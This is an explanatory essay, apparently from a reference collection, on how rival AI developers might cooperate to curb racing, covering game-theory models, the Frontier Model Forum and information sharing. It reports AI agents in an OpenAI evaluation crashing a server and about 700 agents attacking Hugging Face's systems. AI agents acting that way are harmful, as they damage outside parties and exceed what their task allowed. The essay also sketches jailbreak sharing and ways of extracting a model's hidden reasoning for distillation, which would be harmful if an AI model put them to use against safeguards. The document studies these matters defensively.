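# Collaboration between rival AI developers as a remedy for competitive dynamics: forms, precedents and obstacles

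## Why AI developers race and why cooperation is proposed

The companies that train the most capable AI models compete to release them first, so each has a reason to spend less time on safety than it would if the others also waited. Cooperation is a proposed remedy because rivals that shared what they learned about dangers, tested each other's models, or slowed down together could each take more care without falling behind. Researchers at OpenAI made this argument in 2019, and the companies have since tried some of the milder forms of cooperation.

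Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest existing level of capability. In late 2026 there are few of them. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, identified Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the major developers most vocal about regulation. Amazon is also a major developer. Chinese companies compete too, largely with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

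AI developers compete for customers, capital and a small pool of researchers whose pay keeps rising. According to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026), roughly 40% of the stock market depended on the AI narrative by July 2026, and American companies and policymakers feared that slowing down alone would give China the lead. Developers also compete for government business. Anthropic lost the US government as a customer after refusing in February 2026 to give it unfettered access to its AI for military use. According to Desmarais (2026) in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, the government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and OpenAI signed its own deal with the Department of War on February 28.

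### The race to the bottom

Suppose a company has a finished model, and its testers ask for another month because they have seen behaviour they can't explain. The company expects a competitor to launch something comparable in two weeks. Waiting would make a serious failure less likely, but much of the harm from such a failure would fall on people who never bought the product, while the company would lose customers and some recruits to the competitor by waiting. If it were confident that the competitor would also take the month, it could wait and lose very little. It isn't confident, so it launches. The competitor reasons the same way, so both models go out a month early and neither company gains on the other.

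This is a race to the bottom, a competition in which each company cuts safety effort because it expects its rivals to do so. That expectation is enough to cause this even if no company is reckless.

People who have worked inside these companies describe something similar. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, quotes Jan Leike, who resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment in May 2024, complaining that "safety culture and processes have taken a back seat to shiny products." Another OpenAI safety researcher left a few months later and blamed the race itself, saying that even a company that wants to be careful faces others who can cut corners to catch up, which pushes everyone to speed up. People who resign in protest are not a random sample of the staff, but they did see the companies from the inside.

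Outsiders rarely see an AI developer choose between testing and speed. The best-documented recent case concerns a decision to continue testing and training, rather than a launch. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that monitors OpenAI's obligations as a former nonprofit, reconstructed the events of that summer. On June 27, OpenAI staff traced suspicious activity by AI agents to an evaluation the company was running, and advised that stopping it "was not required." On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. Around 700 agents then attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

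Then OpenAI paused some aspects of training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) were still on hold in mid-August. The company restarted its largest run on August 28. It has since described pausing its most capable models as a decision that puts it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

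The July 7 restart may not have been a case of racing. Nothing public ties it to a rival's schedule, and misjudgement would explain it just as well. The August pause is also evidence against the strongest version of the theory, that no company can wait alone, since OpenAI held back without any agreement that others would. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, gave further evidence against it when he told a court that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model, without pushback. But the August pause came after the damage was public, when carrying on had become harmful to OpenAI itself, whereas the worry about a race to the bottom is that companies will skip a month of testing before anything has gone wrong.

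### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

An early proposal for cooperation came from OpenAI, which was itself racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In its 2018 Charter, a statement of the principles by which it would pursue AGI, the company defined the term as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." It was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for adequate precautions, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but one example OpenAI gave of a trigger was a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

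Cooperation is proposed as a way to give the leading AI developer more time. A leader with a competitor close behind risks being overtaken if it waits. If the competitor drops out and lends its staff to the leader, the leader can take an extra month.

The clause is a very loose commitment, though. Felstead points out that the Charter contains no test for which projects count as value-aligned and safety-conscious, or for when one is "close." OpenAI would judge both itself, and it would have to conclude that a competitor was ahead of it and deserved to win, which seems unlikely.

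The clause still stands, in a weak sense. In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Delaware's attorney general set conditions, including that the new company use the principles in the Charter to carry out its mission, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general required the same. But Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) notes that the promise would be legally binding only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation, and it isn't.

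In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that did not include the promise. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) instead wrote that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. OpenAI never withdrew the Charter and still had it on its website, including the clause, in August 2026, so Desmarais goes a little too far in concluding from the new principles that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer competitor. A month later Not For Private Gain asked the company to confirm that it is still committed to the clause and to describe any preparations for carrying it out. There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever invoked it.

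### Safety as a collective action problem

The Charter clause covers one moment near the end of a race. A year later, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, examined the more ordinary competitive pressure that exists throughout. They began by asking why AI should be different from cars or medicines, where companies also compete and the products are mostly safe.

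Customers, courts and regulation usually make companies careful, but all three may be weaker in AI. Customers punish unsafe products only if they can tell which ones are unsafe, and hardly anyone outside a developer can judge the safety of a complex model. Courts make companies pay for harm, but when an autonomous system injures a bystander, it may be unclear who is liable. Regulation can fill these gaps, if it exists. Companies also have less reason to spend money protecting bystanders, who aren't their customers. A car with faulty brakes, for example, endangers pedestrians as well as its owner.

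Competition makes things worse by penalizing delay. If being first brings a larger market share, or early access to scarce chips, data and researchers, then with every month of testing a developer pays the testers' salaries and also risks losing those advantages.

Askell and colleagues conclude that responsible AI development can be a collective action problem, a situation in which everyone would gain if all cooperated but each is tempted not to. By cooperation they mean only developing AI responsibly on the understanding that others will do the same. They name five conditions, including trust, that make this more likely.

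The argument works only if the companies would prefer a safer pace but don't choose it because they are competing with each other. The authors believe this is true of many of them. A developer that is content with the risk it is running gains nothing from an agreement, and only compulsion will slow it down.

A second assumption is that being first is an advantage. The paper acknowledges that it may not be, since a company that enters later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and some studies find that latecomers often do better. Where that holds, there is less pressure to rush, so the paper describes its analysis as covering the more pessimistic scenarios. It also treats companies as if they cared only about profit, though it says this is not plausible and warns that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling.

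The companies now make the argument themselves. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that OpenAI called for shared safety standards in November 2026 so that more cautious developers would not be at a disadvantage against faster ones.

### From sharing information to slowing down

In July 2023, four years after the paper, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit through which the large Western AI companies cooperate on safety and security. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The FMF's *Membership* page lists these six companies, none of which is Chinese. To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a proven commitment to safety, and is willing to contribute.

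The Forum's work sits at the gentle end of a range. "Cooperation" can mean anything from a warning email to a joint halt, and people who argue about it often have different things in mind. From the least binding to the most, the main forms are these:

1. Sharing information. Developers tell each other about flaws in their safeguards, about attackers, and about dangerous abilities they find in their models. A company gives up some secrecy. It admits weaknesses to firms that sell against it, and a warning about a new capability can also tip them off about its next product. All the Forum's members had signed an agreement to do this by March 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

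2. Joint testing and research. A company lets a rival's staff probe its models, or pools people and computing power with the rival on a shared safety problem. It gives up staff time and control over who discovers its faults. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public. Felstead suspects that fear of regulators may have kept unreleased ones out.

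3. Release norms. Developers settle on what research to publish, and on what a model must pass before it goes out. Here a company gives up freedom over its launch dates, and sometimes the revenue from a product that it holds back. Its researchers may give up the credit for work they can't publish.

4. Common standards. Every participant applies the same written tests and thresholds, perhaps with an outside body to enforce them. A company gives up the right to mark its own homework. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes the model as the US regulator that oversees brokers and investment firms.

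5. An agreed slowdown. Several developers limit how fast capabilities improve, or halt certain kinds of training under stated conditions. In the version Felstead describes, a developer whose model fails a safety threshold notifies the others, and all of them stop that line of work until adequate safeguards are in place. A company gives up its lead, or its chance of catching up, and has to believe that the others have really stopped. This is also the form most likely to run into competition law.

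The order is rough, since a signed contract to share information can bind a company more tightly than a slowdown it announces in a blog post. The earlier items on the list, sharing information and testing together, can make each model safer, but they don't change the launch date, so they don't give the company in the example its extra month. The later items, release norms, standards and slowdowns, can give it that month, but they require much more of the company.

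### Other answers to the same problem

Regulation and legal liability are two other proposed remedies. Governments can require every developer to take the same care. By July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan for regulation. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that they agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about the US government's role. Courts can make developers pay for the harm they cause, so a company that rushed a launch would bear the resulting costs.

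Or one company can lead by example. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this the "Race to the Top" and says it was part of the reason for founding the company. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how it works in hiring. When a candidate joins because of a responsible practice, Anthropic asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, Amodei writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers sometimes have a similar effect. After OpenAI signed its military deal, some users boycotted ChatGPT in favour of Anthropic's Claude.

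This is Amodei's own account of a strategy that makes his company look good, and he gives no figures. The mechanism is still believable for practices that recruits and customers can see, but an extra month of testing on an unreleased model is much harder to see. Amodei also concedes that the leading company has the most power to improve other companies' practices, but speeds up the whole field by staying ahead. Besides leading by example, he proposes legislation in the same essay, including speed limits.

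## When rivals gain by cooperating

A company may speed up because it is better off racing whatever its rival does, or only because it doubts that the rival will wait. The two motives look the same from the outside but need different remedies. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps distinguish them.

### A game for two companies

Suppose two companies each choose to be careful or to race. If both are careful, each earns 3. If both race, each earns 1. If only one races, it earns 4 and the careful company earns 0.

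A company that expects its rival to be careful earns 4 by racing and 3 by being careful. If it expects the rival to race, it earns 1 by racing and 0 by being careful. Racing is better in both cases, so both companies race and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by being careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Promising to be careful doesn't help, because each company still does best by breaking the promise.

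Now suppose that racing also endangers the companies themselves. Whenever at least one of them races, there is some chance of a disaster that hurts both, and the expected loss to each is 2.

| | Without the shared loss | With a shared loss of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 for the racer, −2 for the other |
| Both race | 1 each | −1 each |

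A company that expects its rival to be careful now earns 3 by being careful and only 2 by racing, so mutual care is stable. But mutual racing is also stable, because against a racing rival a company gets −1 by racing and −2 by being careful. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. Each company should be careful only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to be careful. In general, if the shared loss is L, that probability must be above 1/L. With a loss of 4, the threshold falls to 25%. With a loss below 1, a company does better by racing even if it is certain its rival will be careful, and the companies are back in the prisoner's dilemma.

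Making the disaster worse lowers the trust a company needs to stay careful, but it never makes mutual racing unstable. Once the rival is racing, the company faces the same expected loss whether or not it races too, so the loss cancels out when it compares its options. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses this kind of cancellation to argue that fear of being beaten will dominate the race to AGI. In the example, though, the loss cancels only because a second racer adds no danger. If joining the race raised the expected loss by more than the 1 a company gains by joining, the company would do better to stay careful even against a racing rival.

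Some of the companies' leaders describe themselves as being in a stag hunt. In January 2026 an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would too. "I think so," he answered. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement for both sides to slow down is "very hard" to get.

These statements are weak evidence. In the table, a company that intends to race still gains if its rival is careful (2 instead of −1), so it has good reason to say it would wait too.

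In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote that exchange and then model two firms that each suspect the other might never stop. With little trust, the firms always race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race forever, and either outcome is self-sustaining. With high trust, endless racing between two rational firms becomes unlikely.

They also found that faster news of a rival's stopping can hurt. It encourages a firm to stop first, since the other will soon notice and follow. But it also means a firm loses little by continuing until it sees the other stop, and if both firms do that, neither stops. In one numerical example with moderate trust, speeding up the news initially eliminated the outcome in which both stop together. Stopping first became worthwhile only when news travelled about four times faster than the speed at which that outcome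 disappeared.

### Cheating that stays hidden

Companies release models every few months, so they face the choice repeatedly and can react to what their rivals did last time. This can be modeled by having the two companies play the original game, without the shared loss, every period. Each is careful until the other races, then races forever.

Let d be the weight that a company puts on the next period compared with this one. A company that keeps to the rule earns 3 every period. A company that cheats earns 4 now and 1 in every later period. Keeping to the rule is at least as good if

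3/(1 − d) ≥ 4 + d/(1 − d), which simplifies to d ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3.

This threshold is low, but it assumes that the rival notices cheating immediately. If cheating stays hidden for k periods, the cheater earns 4 in each of them before the punishment starts. The condition becomes d ≥ (1/3)^(1/k), which is about 0.76 for a delay of 4 periods and 0.91 for a delay of 12.

Even if a period is a month, d can fall below 0.91. No healthy company discounts next month's profits by 9%, but d also includes the chance that the race will still be open next month. Suppose there is a 10% chance each month that the race ends because someone gains a lead that nobody can close. Then d is at most 0.9, and cooperation survives a detection delay of ten months but not eleven. Cooperation is even harder to sustain if the hidden sprint itself wins the race, because the rival then has no way to punish it. Askell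 and colleagues noted in 2019 that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game played once. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, could have that effect.

Two months after their first paper, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) put danger and delay into the same model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms choose how fast to advance, from zero to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of full speed. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's rises.

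What happens depends on the size of the risk, which they summarise as a single hazard rate:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and an arrangement to keep pace with safety forever falls apart.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities improve, without stopping development.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is still stable but unconditional racing is not.

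With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The middle range is a stag hunt again. In the top range, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, because the risk it avoids outweighs the part of its lead it gives up. So a company that pauses alone, as OpenAI did in August 2026, isn't necessarily acting against its interests. In the bottom range, firms can't sustain cooperation against a moderate danger, even though it could still seriously harm everyone else.

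Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm hide its newest models for a fixed time before deploying them. In the middle range, pacing survives only if this delay is short enough. Below that range pacing fails however short the delay, and above it pacing survives however long the delay. The delay matters because a firm that sprints in secret keeps the lead it builds. If safety advances at half of full speed, a year of hidden racing gives the firm a lead worth six months of full-speed work. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

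### When knowing more makes things worse

Rivals that want to catch cheating early need to know how much progress the others have made, but that knowledge can also make them race harder. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) showed this in *Racing to the Precipice*, an early formal model of an AI race in which n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability c, between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking precautions slows a team down.

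The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know nobody's capability, including their own, each weighs the better chance of winning it gets by skimping on safety against the greater risk of disaster if it wins. In equilibrium, with n teams and enmity e, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), or complete safety if that number is above 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en. More teams and more enmity make disaster more likely. A higher μ makes it less likely because capability then matters more to who wins, so a team gains less by cutting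 corners.

If every team's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. A team far ahead can take full precautions, but one with a close rival has to cut them until the rival would gain nothing by cutting its own further.

Setting μ at 2 in the formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

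| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the teams are always safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. When enmity is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for all teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

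This can be reconciled with the argument for quick detection, because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once. They can't punish a rival, so they can use news of its progress only to decide how hard to race. Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can use the same news to catch cheating. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement needs. Ideally, then, rivals would reveal whether they are keeping an agreement without revealing how far they have got, but that is hard if the agreement limits how fast they may advance.

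AI companies seem to react to news of each other's progress. OpenAI started a project on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) cites this case and argues that even a safety warning can have the same effect. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The announcement helped people patch the software, but competitors also learned from it that Anthropic had a model capable of finding the flaws.

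In Ding's model, a rival sometimes speeds up after seeing such a warning, so the most advanced labs, which have the most to lose, keep quiet more often. Paying labs to warn produces more warnings but can also make the rival more likely to speed up after each one. But voluntary warnings reduce the risk overall if a lab's only reason to warn is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too. Whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans is unknown.

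### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues' five conditions correspond to parts of the two-company game. High trust means that a company assigns a high probability to its rival being careful. OpenAI suggested in its summary of the paper that companies could build trust by being open about what they spend on safety, committing publicly to high standards and working together on safety benchmarks. The other four conditions each change a payoff. The table shows the effect of changing each payoff by half a point in the direction that favors cooperation.

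| Condition | Change in the game | Weight on the next period needed (originally 0.33) | Trust needed when there is a shared loss of 2 (originally 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared upside: mutual care pays more | 3 becomes 3.5 | 0.17 | 40% |
| Low exposure: being careful alone costs less | 0 becomes 0.5 | 0.33 | 33% |
| Low advantage: racing alone pays less | 4 becomes 3.5 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Shared downside: mutual racing pays less | 1 becomes 0.5 | 0.29 | 33% |

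Low exposure makes no difference to the repeated game, because a company deciding whether to cheat compares only the payoffs of 4, 3 and 1, not the 0 it would get if betrayed. But it matters a lot to a company deciding whether to be careful before it knows what its rival will do. Limiting the losses of a betrayed company therefore helps cooperation start, while reducing the reward for cheating helps it last.

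Under a proposed windfall clause, developers would promise to share any extraordinary profits from AI. This would reduce how much each developer stands to lose if a rival wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies the idea using Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which sharing the winner's profits with the losers amounts to lower enmity.

### People playing the race

There is little experimental evidence on this. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played in pairs as rival companies. In each round a player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.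 The player in front at the end won a prize of 100, but could lose everything in a setback. The risk of a setback rose with how often that player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

People were not significantly more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, though the experimenters had expected them to be. People's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either, but their rival's last move did. If the players were level and a player had just chosen safe, an unsafe move by the rival nearly doubled the odds that the player would choose unsafe next. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead. The experimenters had not planned the analyses that found these patterns, so the findings need to be replicated.

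Mutual restraint also didn't always benefit players in this game. Over an average race of nine rounds, two players who always chose unsafe would expect about 61 points each at the 10% risk level, compared with 59 if both always chose safe. At the 60% level they would expect only 27, so they had a real reason to cooperate. The experiment is good evidence that people race when their rivals do, but because a player's setback never hurt the rival, it doesn't test whether a shared danger would hold them back.

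Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, extended the game to as many as five companies, played by AI models. They found that adding competitors had no consistent effect. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race, so the result is weak evidence of how real companies would behave.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models have two players, and cooperation in a stag hunt gets harder with more. Suppose there are five companies, and it takes only one of them racing to cause the shared loss and leave the careful companies behind. If a company believes that each of its four rivals has an independent 80% chance of being careful, it can expect all four to be careful with a probability of only 41%, below the 50% it needs to be careful itself.

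In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn modelled market structure and found that above a critical market size, companies race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises another of their results, that splitting the industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. Merging companies might therefore reduce the danger in some circumstances, though it would also reduce the competition that benefits customers.

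Companies can also wait too long. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that companies may hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments, and that too few then enter the market. The two-company game leaves this out, because its careful company never gains from letting the other go first.

The models also treat each company as a single decision-maker. A company that needs to raise money this quarter may care less about next year than its founders do, which lowers d. Staff can have the opposite effect. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development.

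The game's most serious gap is its assumption that both companies know the size of the shared loss and agree on it. In reality nobody knows how likely a disaster is, and developers disagree. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's presentation of its April warning "fear-based marketing", according to Ding. If one company puts the expected loss at 4 and the other at 0.5, the second will race whatever it expects the first to do. If the first company realises this, it will race too. One unworried developer is therefore enough to bring back the race, and assurances from the others won't change its mind.

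Agreement about the danger might not be enough either. A company's payoff includes only its own losses, which can't exceed everything it has, however many other people a disaster harms. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about harm to society.

Others think racing is a mistake even for a selfish company or country. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast doesn't clearly benefit whoever does it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the prisoner's dilemma description, arguing that its supporters overestimate the gains from racing and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states and finds that pausing can be in a state's own interest if the harm from uncontrolled AI is great enough.

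If these arguments are right, the companies have more to gain from cooperation than they think. But a company acts on the loss it expects, so the arguments matter only if its decision-makers believe them. Test results could raise a sceptical company's estimate of the shared loss above 1, if the company accepted them. It would then have a reason to be careful, as long as it trusted the others enough.

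## Sharing information about threats and flaws

A company that thinks racing is safe might change its mind if a rival showed it worrying test results, and a company whose model has a flaw can fix it sooner if whoever finds the flaw reports it. Both require a developer to tell competitors something it would normally keep secret. In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed the main agreement for sharing such information.

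### The March 2025 agreement

Before the signing, the Forum spent about a year with its members' experts and lawyers deciding what the companies could share and what legal protection they needed. It also held trial briefings, in which it helped notify researchers at other companies about jailbreaks that Anthropic had published. A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to do something its safeguards should block.

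The agreement is voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum divides the information it covers into three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that undermine a model's safety or security. A company might pass on a jailbreak that also works on its rivals' models.
- Threats are attempts to break into models or manipulate them. A company might describe a group of attackers and the methods they use.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale. A company might warn that its new model can help someone develop a biological weapon.

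Only members may receive this information, and they may use it only for safety and security. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a May 2026 issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, lists nine permitted uses. For instance, a company can build a test around a rival's jailbreak or generate data to train its own model to resist it.

The published terms don't mention commercial plans such as launch dates, prices and product strategy, which are excluded because they fit none of the three categories. A warning about a dangerous capability can still alert rivals to a coming product. The rules forbid rivals to use the warning that way, but their researchers can't forget it, and it would be hard to prove that a rival had changed its plans because of it.

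The Forum describes only in general terms how companies share reports. It provides a confidential channel and brings together the teams at each company that work on the relevant risk. It has not explained whether its staff screen the reports, whether recipients learn who sent them, or how soon a company should report a flaw after finding it.

### Results without numbers

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reviewed the first year of its information-sharing agreement. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* lists security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols among the things members had shared. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, which are requests about biology or computer security that could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. In the May issue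 brief, the Forum credited the sharing with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but gave no example.

The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified to a US House subcommittee in June. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, counted the channel among the Forum's successes and recommended strengthening existing channels rather than creating new ones. He also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control laws.

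None of these accounts includes a count of reports, and the Forum has not published how many its members have sent, how many members have sent any, or how many flaws they fixed as a result. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives the number and value of the research grants the Forum helped to fund, but none of these figures. Keeping the contents of reports secret makes sense because the details of a jailbreak would help attackers, but a yearly total would not. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether members send reports often or have sent only a handful.

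Some indirect evidence suggests that defences spread slowly even among the Forum's members. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI safeguards, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models withstood the attacks, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 each broke for under $300. Grok's developer, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), is not a member of the Forum, but Google helped to found it. FAR.AI also drew up a minimum standard for safeguards that includes only defences some developers already use. Google's model was a few months older than Anthropic's, which explains part of the gap. Google may also have known about the better defences and decided against them, in which case sharing more information would not help.

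The Forum's most tangible product so far is a common scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, released in November 2026. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compares it to CVSS, the standard system for scoring software vulnerabilities. An assessor scores how much ability the jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, and how easy it is to use and to discover. Without a shared scale, one company may rush to fix a flaw that another ignores. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, the Forum still has to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings. The announcement includes supportive statements from every member except Meta.

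### Sharing, reporting and response

Voluntary sharing is easy to confuse with two other things that companies do when something goes wrong. The Forum's May brief separates them roughly like this:

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | All the time, ideally before any harm | After an event that meets a set definition | As soon as the company identifies an incident |
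| Who takes part | Developers, researchers, governments | The company and a government authority | The company's own teams, with outside help if needed |
| Why | To learn from each other | Usually because a law or order requires it | To contain the damage and recover |

OpenAI's trouble in the summer of 2026 shows how voluntary sharing differs from incident response and incident reporting. Neither the suspicious activity by its AI agents in June nor the server crash a week later harmed anyone outside the company, so a reporting law might well not have covered them. Voluntary sharing suits early warnings like these, because other developers running similar evaluations would still have wanted to know. After the agents attacked Hugging Face, stopping them and repairing the damage was incident response, and formally notifying an authority would be incident reporting. The Forum publishes nothing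 about individual reports, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI warned the other members in June.

The Frontier Model Forum told a US government workshop in May 2026 that it plays no part in mandatory reporting. It also argues that telling other companies about a flaw should not trigger a duty to report it to a regulator, because companies would share less if it did. They probably would, but the Forum's position also suits companies that would prefer not to report.

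### The distillation case

The best-known use of the channel concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reports that by April the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to help detect distillation by Chinese competitors.

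To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The most valuable answers include the original model's step-by-step reasoning, which companies usually hide from users. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes ways to obtain this reasoning anyway. A copier can ask for worked solutions to hard science problems, submit a chain of reasoning for the model to correct, or have the model grade answers and explain its grades. Ordinary customers make the same requests, so a single request is weak evidence of copying. Pooling information could help because a copier who spreads requests across three companies may look ordinary to each of them but suspicious when they combine their records.

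The companies present this as a safety matter. Distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards, and if the copier then releases the new model openly, anyone can use it for cyberattacks. Meserole told Congress that efforts to secure critical infrastructure would fail unless the US also dealt with distillation. Copying also narrows the leading developer's advantage, which in Armstrong and colleagues' model can leave that developer less room for precautions.

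Distillation is also a commercial matter. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, supports the sharing of information but also calls distillation "a significant business risk", since many leading Chinese models are cheaper than American ones or free. China's commerce ministry describes distillation as common practice, including among US companies, and accuses Washington of trying to suppress competition, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026).

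The ministry has an obvious interest in giving this answer, and Chinese documents themselves contain evidence of copying. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output to train Chinese ones. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) notes that prominent US developers also build products on Chinese open models. But a developer that releases an open model under a permissive licence has agreed to such use, whereas the American companies' terms of service forbid the distillation they complain about.

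The companies probably have both safety and commercial motives for objecting to distillation. If a Chinese developer distilled an American model and added strong safeguards of its own, the copy would be much less dangerous, but it would take just as many customers, and the copying would still break the terms of service. So safety can't be the companies' only reason for objecting.

Whatever the motive, the case is weak evidence that rivals will share information when doing so could harm their own interests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each benefit from the others' reports about copiers, and the reports mostly expose somebody outside the group. Telling a competitor about a flaw in one's own model would be a harder test of willingness to share. There is also no public evidence that the sharing has reduced distillation. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports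 that in September 2026 OpenAI accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of distillation on a wide scale.

### How banks share, and why members free-ride

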